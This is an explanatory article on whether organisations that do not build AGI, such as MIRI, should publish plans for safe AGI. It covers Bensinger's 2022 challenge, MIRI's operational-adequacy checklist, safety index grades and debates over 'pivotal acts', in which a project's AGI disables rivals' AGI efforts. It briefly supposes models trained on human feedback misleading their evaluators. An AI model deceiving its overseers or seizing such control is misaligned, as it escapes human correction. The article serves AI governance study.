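# Should organisations that do not build AGI publish plans for building it safely?

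## The question and the 2022 exchange that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, say they are trying to build it. Many researchers inside and outside those companies think such a system could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Work on preventing this is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

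A developer is an organisation that is trying to build AGI or frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day. A non-developer works on AI risk or policy and is not trying to build AGI. Many organisations concerned about AI risk are non-developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on alignment for longer than most developers have existed. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and grades developers.

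Several organisations that do not build AGI have published documents on how someone should run a safe AGI project. Others have declined to, kept their thinking private, or published plans for stopping AGI instead. Whether these organisations should write such documents depends partly on how a plan helps an organisation that isn't building AGI, and partly on what kind of document readers think it is.

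A contingency plan sets out what to do if a stated condition holds, as an evacuation notice sets out what to do in a fire. Writing one does not imply an intention to bring the condition about, which here is that someone builds AGI. A recommendation, such as "AI companies should publish their alignment strategies", states what a named actor ought to do but binds nobody. A commitment states what the speaker will do, and others may hold the speaker to it. OpenAI made one in July 2023. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike, who co-led the company's new alignment team, said that OpenAI was committing 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's work. One document can combine these types. For example, a company's pledge to pause training if a model shows dangerous abilities is both a contingency plan and a commitment.

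### A challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind

On 1 December 2022, Rob Bensinger posted *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field debates, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. He was writing up a point that his MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted to publicise. OpenAI had recently published a blog post, "Our approach to alignment research", describing its plan to train AI systems on human feedback, train models to help people find flaws in AI outputs, and use AI systems to advance alignment research. Bensinger summarised the approach as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it but praised OpenAI for having a plan and sharing it publicly.

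They then challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same by coming up with a plan, writing it up and publicly announcing it as the organisation's current plan. The plan could branch where the company expected to resolve an uncertainty later, and the company could leave sensitive parts vague. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one, whether better or worse than OpenAI's. Soares guessed that individuals at the two companies probably had plans or pieces of plans, but that the organisations had not agreed on any of them. If so, he wanted each organisation to pick one now and write down the disagreements.

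Bensinger thought nobody should expect a plan to come true, but he argued that writing one is still useful because it makes a project state its crucial assumptions concretely and in one place. People can then notice where assumptions conflict and, when new information overturns one, update the beliefs, strategies and policies that depended on it. He argued that publishing plans also lets the field debate them and think about the big picture, and leads organisations to compete, in a sense, to have the sanest plan.

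Bensinger accepted two reasons for a plan to be vague. Some good ideas sound weird, and a short public document that cannot properly explain them may make readers more resistant to them later. Part of a plan may also depend on the organisation's own view of how AGI works, and publishing that part could help others build more capable systems. He did not think either reason justified publishing nothing, and he wanted something much more concrete than a resolution to work out how to build AGI and then be especially conscientious about safety.

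The other half of the post was a challenge to readers. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of publishing their own criticism of OpenAI's plan, but they wanted other people to make it unnecessary by publishing critiques first. A member of OpenAI's alignment team replied that the team would welcome more critiques, and readers wrote them. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* took its writer about a week. In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, another reader thanked OpenAI's team and argued for openness much as Bensinger had, saying that public discussion makes people more likely to find the flaws in their own plans.

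One reader spent two hours on the challenge and could not get past the question of who endorsed the plan. The reader argued that the research OpenAI described would also make AI systems more capable, so if the plan failed, OpenAI would have made matters worse by trying it. The reader found it hard to believe that the leadership of a company building AGI would adopt such a strategy, and so assumed that only the alignment team stood behind the post and that the team had no say over the rest of the company. The reader also complained that OpenAI had given no way to notice if its assumptions turned out false, which bears directly on Bensinger's reasons. The reader thought OpenAI had published only a plan for making a plan, and wanted the company to make its assumptions explicit, attach predictions that could refute them, and set up a system for checking the predictions and changing course.

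Bensinger had described the same blog post as OpenAI's plan "as an organization". So two attentive readers disagreed about whether OpenAI endorsed the post, even though it was about work the company was doing.

On the EA Forum people argued mostly about procedure. One commenter thought MIRI should have shown a draft to the three companies first. Another replied that a norm of clearing drafts with the organisations they discuss had already kept important things from being published, because it doubled or tripled the effort of writing them. The counter-argument was that MIRI should take more care than an ordinary poster, because people in that community take its criticisms seriously even when they are flawed, which makes it harder for less prominent people to disagree. That argument applies at least as strongly when MIRI, or any well-known non-developer, publishes a plan. On the facts, one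 commenter expected that both companies had done a fair amount of strategic thinking but might lack a consensus or a document setting it out, much as Soares had guessed. These were outsiders' guesses, and Bensinger offered to amend the post if staff at either company could correct it.

### Does MIRI owe a plan of its own?

A reader commented on the LessWrong copy to ask what MIRI's current plan was. The reader knew that MIRI had moved away from Agent Foundations, its older programme of theoretical research into how intelligent agents reason, but could not remember what came next.

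A member of MIRI's staff answered at length, with input from colleagues but from a personal point of view. The staff member recommended that groups already pushing the frontier of AI capabilities make plans that aim at a pivotal act, which in MIRI's usage is an action large enough to prevent later AI projects from causing a catastrophe. An organisation trying to build AGI needs a plan for aligning and deploying it, the staff member wrote, but MIRI was not pushing the frontier. The staff member added that MIRI as an organisation had no plan at that time for solving alignment.

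MIRI had a rule for allocating its money and attention. If an alignment idea offered even a little hope and lacked funding, MIRI made sure it got some, whether the work happened at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offered significant hope, MIRI would probably make it the organisation's new focus and put everything into it. It had done so with its research directions of 2017 to 2020, but concluded in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly. By the end of 2022, the staff member knew of no idea that offered significant hope. Yudkowsky and Soares were meanwhile sharing their models of the problem and watching for something better. MIRI's rule is a modest conditional plan for funding research, and it does not cover what to do when somebody builds AGI.

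Others in the thread debated whether an organisation that does not build AGI should publish a plan for building it safely. One commenter answered that MIRI isn't developing an AGI. Someone replied that MIRI wants to build a friendly AI (an older term for an AGI that reliably acts in humanity's interest), so it is relevant what MIRI would do if it thought it could build one, or if it thought someone else was about to build AGI. A defender responded that MIRI's people had written far more about how one might go about building AGI than any of the institutions actually building it. The defender thought it made sense for a very small group that was not trying to build AGI to have no plan of the kind a developer has.

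The original questioner did not think the amount of writing settled the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares had written a lot, but they were not the whole of MIRI, and the questioner asked whether the other researchers had agreed. In a correction, the questioner added that Soares was MIRI's executive, so MIRI would presumably endorse his public comments on building an AGI.

That inference is easy to make, and it shows how people can mistake remarks about a hypothetical project for an organisation's position. In the same thread, a MIRI employee had been careful not to speak for colleagues and had written that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment.

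The rejoinder treats two separate conditions as one. The first is that MIRI might build AGI itself, which would make it a would-be developer with the same obligations as other developers. There was some basis for this, since in a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky had described his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one. By 2022, though, MIRI had no project to build AGI, or even an approach it considered promising enough to focus on. The second condition is that someone else is about to build AGI. This did not depend on MIRI's ambitions, and every organisation in the field had reason to think about it. "MIRI isn't developing an AGI" is therefore a good answer only to the first condition.

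### Which reasons for planning survive without a project

Bensinger addressed his reasons to AGI projects. Some of them reach further than others.

A non-developer has to decide whom to fund, what to research and which policies to back, and those choices depend on some picture of how AGI will arrive and who will be in charge of it. MIRI's funding rule is an example, because nobody can judge whether an idea offers a scrap of hope without a view of what a successful project would need. Describing such a project on paper lets people see the assumptions behind that view and catch any that conflict. Non-developers get nearly all of this benefit. It is a little weaker for them because a developer's plan is tested by budgets, deadlines and training runs, while a plan for somebody else's project may never be tested.

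Publishing a plan helps a non-developer least in acting on what it later learns. If OpenAI learned that models trained on human feedback were misleading their evaluators, it could change how it trained the next model. MIRI could change its essays and grants, but the most important decisions in a plan for an AGI project belong to a developer that may not have adopted the plan or even read it.

The competition for the sanest plan, on the other hand, might go better with outsiders in it. A non-developer has no product to ship, so it can propose steps that would make a company lose its lead, and readers can compare the company's own plan with these. But it can propose anything, since it will never have to carry the plan out. That makes it fairly easy to look sane, and readers should discount for it.

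Both reasons for vagueness also apply to organisations that do not build AGI. They can still leak an insight into how to build it. And if an organisation's only influence is through argument, explaining a strange idea badly may harm it more than it would a company.

Bensinger's reasons all concern clear thinking and public debate. They don't depend on anyone being able to hold the planner to the plan, so a recommendation or a contingency plan can provide most of what he wanted without promising anything. The questioner on LessWrong instead wanted to know how MIRI would behave if AGI were close. That is also a reason to plan, and a strong one for an organisation with the power to build AGI or stop others from building it, but a much weaker one for a small research group that can do neither.

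### What developers have published since

Six months after the challenge, specialists were close to unanimous that AGI developers should publish their plans. *New Survey* (2023), which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote for GovAI, reports the responses of 51 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society, out of 92 invited. The experts rated their agreement with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. The statement that companies should publish their strategies for ensuring that their systems are safe and aligned ranked 18th by average agreement, behind measures such as pre-deployment risk assessments and outside audits, but it was one of only seven with which no respondent disagreed. However, respondents could skip that statement, and the researchers had hand-picked the sample for expertise and availability. The survey asked only about AGI companies, so it doesn't show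 whether anyone else should publish a plan.

OpenAI kept publishing, and in 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Planning for AGI and beyond". He showed a draft to at least one critic, who later posted the notes as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. Altman wrote that if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, OpenAI would significantly change its plans. A commenter took this to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop its continuous releases and reassess, but Altman specified neither a threshold nor a particular action.

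The alignment team that Leike described to AXRP aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month that Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left the company.

For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The larger developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all published and updated safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities a company will watch for and what it will do about them. Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The grades in three of the six areas show where the companies are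 weak. The "existential safety" area covers threats to humanity's survival.

| Company | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- | F |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

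The leading companies tell the public a fair amount, but the reviewers were not persuaded that any of them was ready for what it was trying to build. They called the companies' efforts on existential safety, such as monitoring models' reasoning or adding provisions on loss of control, "entirely inadequate". David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal and one of the seven reviewers, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans scandalous. After the previous edition, in December 2025, Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) had already reported the institute's finding that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence.

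These grades average the judgements of seven people, who could weight the indicators as they saw fit and were recruited by an institute that campaigns on the issue. The grades also rest largely on public material. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so an F may partly reflect a missing response. Anthropic and OpenAI did answer, so this cannot explain their D+.

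Publishing the promises has not kept them in place either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute responded with advice for each company. It urged Anthropic to restore its pause commitments and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and told Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and decide which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

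## MIRI's checklist for an adequate AGI project

The defender who thought MIRI's people had written more about building AGI than the companies building it could have cited a document MIRI released on LessWrong six months earlier, on 30 May 2022. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out the qualities an AGI project would need before a researcher who cared about the common good should join it. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, after he complained that there was "no good guy group in AGI" and an AI researcher asked him what a good one would look like.

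### The six dimensions and their levels

Yudkowsky graded projects on six dimensions:

- Trustworthy command means that the people with legal and practical control of the project's code, ideas and any running AGI deserve that control.
- Research closure means that the organisation can keep its discoveries inside a trusted group, where most research groups publish by default.
- Operational security, or opsec, means that outsiders such as foreign intelligence agencies cannot steal the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
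- Common good commitment means that leaders and staff credibly care about people alive today and about the very long-run future.
- Alignment mindset means that somebody with technical control understands AI well enough to invent new and deep safety measures, and that everybody expects alignment to be extremely hard and dangerous.
- Resources means enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects.

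The researcher had asked for minimal, adequate and good performance on each dimension. Yudkowsky tended to distinguish only between adequate and not adequate, but he added more levels to suit the question. A "token" project makes only a gesture, an "improving" project has made real progress but still fails, and an "adequate" project passes. Command, opsec and resources also have an "excellent" level, and resources has one above that, which he labelled "unrealistic".

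A project has token closure when everyone accepts that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas from outsiders. A researcher can decline to publish a discovery that would make AI more capable, but colleagues reply that somebody else will publish it in six months, and they suspect the researcher of arrogance. A project is improving once its leaders approve a closed group, or silo, whose members understand why secrecy matters and can be cautious without looking boastful or lazy. It is adequate when everyone on the project understands and agrees with the need for secrecy, and people receive only the information they need.

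Each higher level of opsec protects against a more capable thief. Token opsec keeps strangers from wandering through the building. At the improving level, "Your little brother cannot steal the IP", because the project encrypts its material and the people in the silo sign non-disclosure agreements. At the adequate level, a major government could not quietly steal the code unless it made a special effort. Staff pass screening like that for a government security clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded server room with no outside network connection instead of on Amazon's cloud. Excellent opsec is military-grade. An outsider could check most of these measures, which is not true of every dimension.

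| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes alignment work, or wants an AGI in every household, holds power | A contract gives the alignment-aware researchers, not the board, control of the code and ideas | Every board member understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the disks if it tries to release the AI |
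| Common good commitment | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship, and make vague promises about sharing the benefits | Leaders openly favour a kind future and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders commit to an explicit long-run goal, and put not destroying humanity ahead of their own good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI won't automatically obey them, and employ people on the technical problem | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect some extra effort | A proven inventor of deep alignment measures leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority, and the project writes down its assumptions and monitors them |
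| Resources | Donors and good researchers find the project credible | The project can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field | The project has a two-year lead that rivals might not close even if they tried |

Yudkowsky's long-run goal was something like coherent extrapolated volition, his term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

The levels above adequate describe things he mostly advised against pursuing. He imagined the government of Iceland officially approving and protecting a project, but thought that trying to arrange this would probably make matters worse. He thought the same of seeking military-grade security, because he did not trust the command of any organisation able to provide it. The unrealistic level is a single global project with a decade or more to spare for alignment. He told readers not to try to create such a project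 because they would only create a more dangerous competitor.

### Why the pass marks are so high

Yudkowsky set the checklist's standards for the scenario he expected, in which the first project with AGI would spend at least a year unable to align the system well enough to use it to stop other projects from destroying the world. During that time, anyone with the code could destroy the world by removing the safety measures and running the system at full power. He also thought that a rival who learned only the key ideas might build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour. If he is right, a project that cannot keep its code and key ideas secret has failed, however good its research.

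He demanded moral commitment for a similar reason. He expected the first usable AGI to be a limited system that needed constant supervision and couldn't defend against a true superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to control what anyone else did with AGI, and would hold an effective veto over the long-run future.

Someone with a different forecast would set the grade boundaries differently. If several companies reach AGI gradually and at about the same time, a leak from one of them adds less danger, and perhaps none of them can gain a two-year lead. Yudkowsky put the scenario next to the grades so readers can see which grades depend on it. Bensinger later gave this as his main reason for wanting written plans.

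### Grading an invented company

A hypothetical company has 400 staff, rich investors and a two-year lead. Its command rates as "improving" because a contract gives its alignment researchers control of its models, but the rating is no higher because two board members believe that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be friendly. Its closure is also "improving", because forty researchers work in an approved silo while the other 360 publish as they like. Its opsec is "improving" too. The company encrypts its code and the forty have signed non-disclosure agreements, but it rents cloud servers and has never screened anyone.

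The founders say publicly that they want a kind future and would give away a cancer cure, but they have no explicit long-run aim, so the project rates "improving" on the common good. The safety team does sound work and the chief executive expects alignment to take extra effort. However, the chief executive can overrule the team's head, and nobody has written down what the company's safety approach assumes, so the project also rates "improving" on alignment mindset. It rates "adequate" only on resources.

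The company fails because a project has to be adequate on all six dimensions. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, its two-year lead makes things worse, because this company will probably get to AGI first. Buying a small laboratory where everyone has passed screening and accepts secrecy wouldn't help either. He reasoned that a merged project gets the lower of the two grades on closure and opsec, because it still has an open part and unscreened people in the building.

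A researcher wondering whether to join the company now has an answer, and the company has a list of gaps. Some have obvious fixes, such as screening staff and moving the models to a guarded room. But the checklist gives no guidance on which gap to close first, what to give up in exchange, or what to do with the AGI once the company has one.

### A standard, with a place in a plan

A plan for an AGI project sets out who will do what, and in what order. MIRI's checklist includes no steps, dates or builder, and applies equally to DeepMind, a government or a future company. MIRI could publish it without suggesting that MIRI intended to build AGI, and nobody could later accuse MIRI of failing to follow it.

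The checklist fits into a longer sequence of steps that MIRI set out in a 2017 strategy summary, which Bensinger quoted under Yudkowsky's post. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to think, and to reach it somebody would have to end the immediate danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for an "operationally adequate" project with a technological lead to build a minimal aligned AGI and understand its inner workings well. Before then, MIRI would do research to help leading developers choose designs that would be easier to align. The summary promised more detail on what made a project adequate, which appeared more than four years later.

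Yudkowsky doubted that a project could succeed by following fixed written advice. He expected some of the deep ideas in any written alignment scheme to turn out to be wrong or missing, so somebody on the project would have to notice before a disaster and invent replacements. He didn't think a brilliant programmer with only ordinary caution could do that. This is a serious objection to any outsider's plan, since the outsider won't be on the project when the plan needs changing. A checklist partly avoids the objection by grading whether the project has someone who can make the changes.

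But somebody has to recognise that person. Yudkowsky compared the difficulty to Graham's Design Paradox, named after the essayist Paul Graham, who observed that a company without taste in design can't tell which designers are good. Likewise, leaders without alignment mindset can't distinguish useful paranoia from empty talk about safety, and Yudkowsky had no instructions for acquiring it that didn't depend on particular people. He wrote that a new project essentially had to trust him or Soares, though he wouldn't rule out one under the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but he was also one of the very few people he thought could help a developer meet the standard he had set. A developer who doubted his judgement had no other way to find out how it rated on the dimension he considered hardest.

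### Verdicts on the projects of 2017

No project passed the checklist. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for adequate resources but needed to publish less. OpenAI seemed further behind to him on several dimensions. He considered OpenAI's safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, but as far as he knew, none of it applied to serious AGI. He placed both companies at the bottom on alignment mindset.

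He was blunt about individuals. He said that Larry Page, co-founder of DeepMind's owner Google, expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and that Elon Musk had apparently wanted in 2015 to open-source superhuman AI. He said OpenAI would fail to reach even the token level for command if Musk could sway a majority of its board. The published version adds that Musk left the board in February 2018.

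Yudkowsky guessed that it might become possible to save the Earth if DeepMind closed itself to the silo level, adopted adequate operational security, put the silo under trustworthy command and somehow gained alignment mindset within it. If he had a lot of money and wanted to get a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would pick the researchers who could pass screening and refound a separate organisation around them. These two suggestions, each one sentence long, are the closest the document comes to a plan.

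### Release and reception

Although MIRI kept much of its research private in those years, Bensinger said the document was delayed because staff, who had long wanted to release it, repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked. He eventually proposed publishing the original with light edits, and Yudkowsky agreed on the condition that reminders of its date appear throughout. By then MIRI was less sure of the best path and thought more candid discussion would improve humanity's chances. Yudkowsky and Soares had also stopped concentrating on their own alignment research, so sharing their thinking took less time from other work.

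Readers praised the document's candour. One was glad that an organisation had published something it once felt it couldn't, though Bensinger gave a slightly different history. Another later wrote that the document had helped them understand the case for AI risk more than any other, because it made them picture a real organisation.

Most of the practical doubts were about closure and opsec. One commenter argued that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that everyone who understands a project might warn its team against doing something stupid. Nobody from MIRI answered this. The checklist also requires a project to keep testing its alignment assumptions, and closure conflicts with this by reducing the number of people who can test them. A project could ease the conflict by publishing its safety reasoning while keeping its code and architecture secret. Another reader pointed out that securing a server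 room doesn't stop researchers from leaving and taking what they know to a competitor.

Yudkowsky suggested that the US National Security Agency could reach the "improving" level on resources. A commenter replied that the agency's managers wouldn't be able to tell real AI research from bluffing. The commenter added that security clearances mainly filter out likely spies and don't teach discretion, and proposed a test in which one employee earns a bonus for extracting secrets from another section.

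Someone also asked whether an adequate project might already exist in secret. Bensinger answered that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on every dimension, and he didn't think a secret one was plausible. If one appeared, he would generally want to announce it loudly so people could put their resources behind it. He described the criteria as "first-order-obvious boxes to check", which fits opsec much better than alignment mindset.

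### Who has used it

The checklist reached developers mainly through reading lists. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Ideas for AI labs* (2023) put it first under "Desiderata". Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, listed it as related reading in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), which urged AI companies to make organisational adequacy one of their top three priorities. Arnold questioned whether a company using weaker AI to help align stronger AI could stop when the next model looked too dangerous, since staff might evade the rules or leave for a less careful rival. He cited an Iowa hospital group whose own figures suggested that it had taken eight years to bring down its rate of serious accidents, and noted that some people expected AGI sooner than that. He therefore told any organisation that planned to use this approach, and was not already highly reliable, to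 start becoming so at once. The checklist does not address how long such changes take.

There is no public sign that any developer has graded itself on the six dimensions or that any evaluator has adopted them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also grade companies in six areas, but they use their own indicators. In 2023 a reader asked under Yudkowsky's post whether it would be updated and how it related to safety frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, but nobody in the thread replied.

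## MIRI on pivotal acts: advice to others or its own plan

Researchers can use the six dimensions to judge whether to trust an AGI project, but the dimensions don't cover what the project should do with an AGI once it has one. MIRI's answer was to build a limited system, use it for one large action that stops anyone else's AGI from destroying the world, and then take as long as necessary over everything else. Because this would let a small group decide what the rest of the world may build, people have argued about whether MIRI was advising others or describing something it meant to do itself.

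### An AGI that takes orders

MIRI's terms come mostly from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. "Paint this car pink" is such an order, because the job is over once the car is pink. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. A sovereign that followed coherent extrapolated volition would work out what was good for humanity and then do it.

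A task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe. It can check with its user before and during a task. Its designers can try to limit its abilities to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. They also have less to specify, since explaining to a machine how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of right and wrong. Still, the article says only that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

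Limiting an AGI is hard too. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, wrote that the aim is to avoid running a dangerous search, which is better than trying to ensure it returns the right answer. But becoming more capable helps an AGI achieve almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress its tendency to do so throughout the system. An AGI can also often derive a forbidden skill from more general ones.

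Paul Christiano disputed the trade-off in the comments under the Arbital article. A genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, and he thought this would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that predicts what its user would say and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky replied that a sovereign was more likely than not to be much harder to build than a genie. A critic on LessWrong suspected the reverse, because what a given agent wants may be a natural concept, and so easier to convey than a seemingly simple task like putting a strawberry on a plate. If Christiano was right about genies, only a project far ahead of its rivals could use one, which is one more reason for the two-year lead that Yudkowsky asked for in his checklist.

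The article also acknowledges a non-engineering disadvantage of task-directed AGI. Its users face the temptation to abuse their position every time they give it an order, whereas the makers of a sovereign can abuse theirs mainly while they are building it.

### Acts that change the odds

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until late 2021 the term also covered catastrophes, but researchers needed a word for the positive actions only, and an editor changed the page after checking with Yudkowsky. The article cautions against stretching the term, because almost any research is relevant to survival through some indirect chain of effects. For example, someone with a grant for AI safety might prefer to write about robotic cars putting truckers out of work, and then argue that unemployment slows growth, makes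 countries more hostile and so worsens an AI arms race.

Arbital explains the standard for a pivotal act with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal either, because the dealing continues as before.

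An AGI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed would pass. In a month the copies would get more than 800 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would have a far better chance than fifty people racing the rest of the world. Arbital's other candidates include making some humans much more intelligent than anyone alive today, and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage.

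So the formal definition is wider than the usual one, in which a pivotal act is an action that prevents later AI projects from causing a catastrophe. According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context and never read the article.

MIRI chose among pivotal acts by the principle of minimality. Whoever builds the first AGI is in great danger, and the danger grows with the system's power, so the builder should give the AGI the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. MIRI judged a plan's danger more by the kind of thinking the AGI has to do than by how alarming the plan looks from outside.

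For example, suppose a project could stop its rivals by having its AGI either persuade governments to ban AGI or design molecular machines that disable computer chips. Persuading governments would require the AGI to model human minds in detail and be good at changing them, but it could design the machines while knowing hardly anything about people. Arbital calls a system with this kind of ignorance a behaviorist genie. On MIRI's principle, designing the machines may be the safer plan, even though it sounds more like science fiction.

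The same principle applies inside the AGI. If it is dangerous for the system to search every field of knowledge for a way to reach its goal, most of its operations should search only one field. Its programmers should be able to see each wider search, permit it in advance and check the result.

MIRI's 2017 strategy summary called the time of immediate danger from AGI the acute risk period. MIRI hoped an adequate project would end that period by using task-based AGI systems to develop some protective technology. The summary did not say which organisation would run the project, and the Arbital articles refer only to "users", "programmers" and "operators". None of these texts says whether MIRI meant to be the operator.

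### Advice to groups that MIRI did not trust

By 2022 it was clearer who the advice was for. The MIRI staff member who answered the request for a plan recommended that groups already at the frontier carry out a pivotal act, choosing the one they believed was easiest to align among those that would end the acute risk period.

A commenter objected that telling humanity it needs a pivotal act is very different from telling those groups to attempt one. The commenter wrote that pivotal acts require a lot of good judgement, and that researchers who push AI capabilities forward have shown bad judgement by doing so.

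The objection is good, and MIRI's own checklist supports it, because no project had passed when MIRI published the checklist six months before the staff member's comment. Someone could defend the advice as damage limitation by arguing that these groups will build AGI whatever MIRI thinks and that a minimal plan is better than an ambitious one. But the advice would then need a condition, such as "only if you meet the standard" or "only if you refuse to stop", and the comment included neither.

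Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher, thought that even a well-qualified institution should not intend to carry out a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that an institution that aims at such an act, or is merely willing to carry one out, causes side effects that might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act.

Suppose a company says it will use its AGI to shut down everyone else's. Its competitors then have a reason to hide their safety findings and to hurry, since finishing second means being shut down. Governments have a reason to treat the company as a threat. Employees who do not want to take part may leave, and they may be the most scrupulous ones. This damage to trust and cooperation happens years before the company has an AGI, and even if it never gets one.

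Critch thought humanity should change course substantially, but he objected to a single person, institution or AI system making the whole change. He wanted to reach a pivotal outcome through a process that many actors share.

His argument is about institutions that would carry out the act, but it could also apply to a small nonprofit that only writes about it. When a respected nonprofit recommends pivotal acts to every frontier developer, each developer has reason to wonder whether its rivals have accepted the advice. The recommendation could therefore reduce trust between companies even if none of them adopts it. How much it did so in practice is unknown.

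A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complained instead that the concept makes the problem harder. The commenter thought people are tempted to replace the messy, ambiguous task of reducing AI risk with a crisp one, such as inventing nanobots that destroy computer chips, even though the crisp task is harder. They also challenged readers to name pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

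### The dispute of 2025

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2025) returned to an argument he had been having with Yudkowsky, on and off, since 2004. He first wrote that MIRI's plan had been to build a friendly AI "to take over the world" and so reduce the risk of human extinction. After others objected, he changed this to a plan, from about 2013, to build a "world-altering" friendly AI, and noted the change in a footnote.

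Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. A careful team would therefore never have switched the system on, which would have made the plan pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. He compared this with cryptography, where researchers publish security proofs and experts everywhere have reasons to attack the algorithms, yet someone still finds a false assumption years later. MIRI's team would have been working quickly and in secret on a harder problem.

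Dai also objected that the plan relied on MIRI's own controversial moral philosophy and would have given a small group enormous power, and that most people would have refused permission if they had known about it. He thought the plan had predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race to build AGI.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, took the other side, partly as devil's advocate. As he understood it, MIRI's case was that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults could not refute that case. He argued that an international project would probably have the same faults, and that if it waited for the world to agree, someone else would build superintelligence first. He also distinguished MIRI's intention to build an AI from its efforts to publicise the danger, and doubted that the intention had sped up the race. He guessed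 that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful.

Byrnes's reply partly answers Critch as well. If somebody will seize a decisive lead whatever happens, a careful group's refusal to plan for one does not keep the world cooperative. But Critch argued that such plans themselves make cooperation less likely, so anyone comparing a pivotal act with "every other plan" must account for how the alternatives get worse once people know about the intention. Dai preferred to use cloning or embryo selection to raise more people of exceptional intelligence, and to delay AI until they were grown. Byrnes expected that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research along with the safety work.

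The argument over the words "take over the world" was mainly between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Habryka said he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he remembered it, MIRI's strategy was to make technical progress on alignment, build up a public research field and help the people who would make the big decisions about AGI think more sanely. He acknowledged that he knew much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential.

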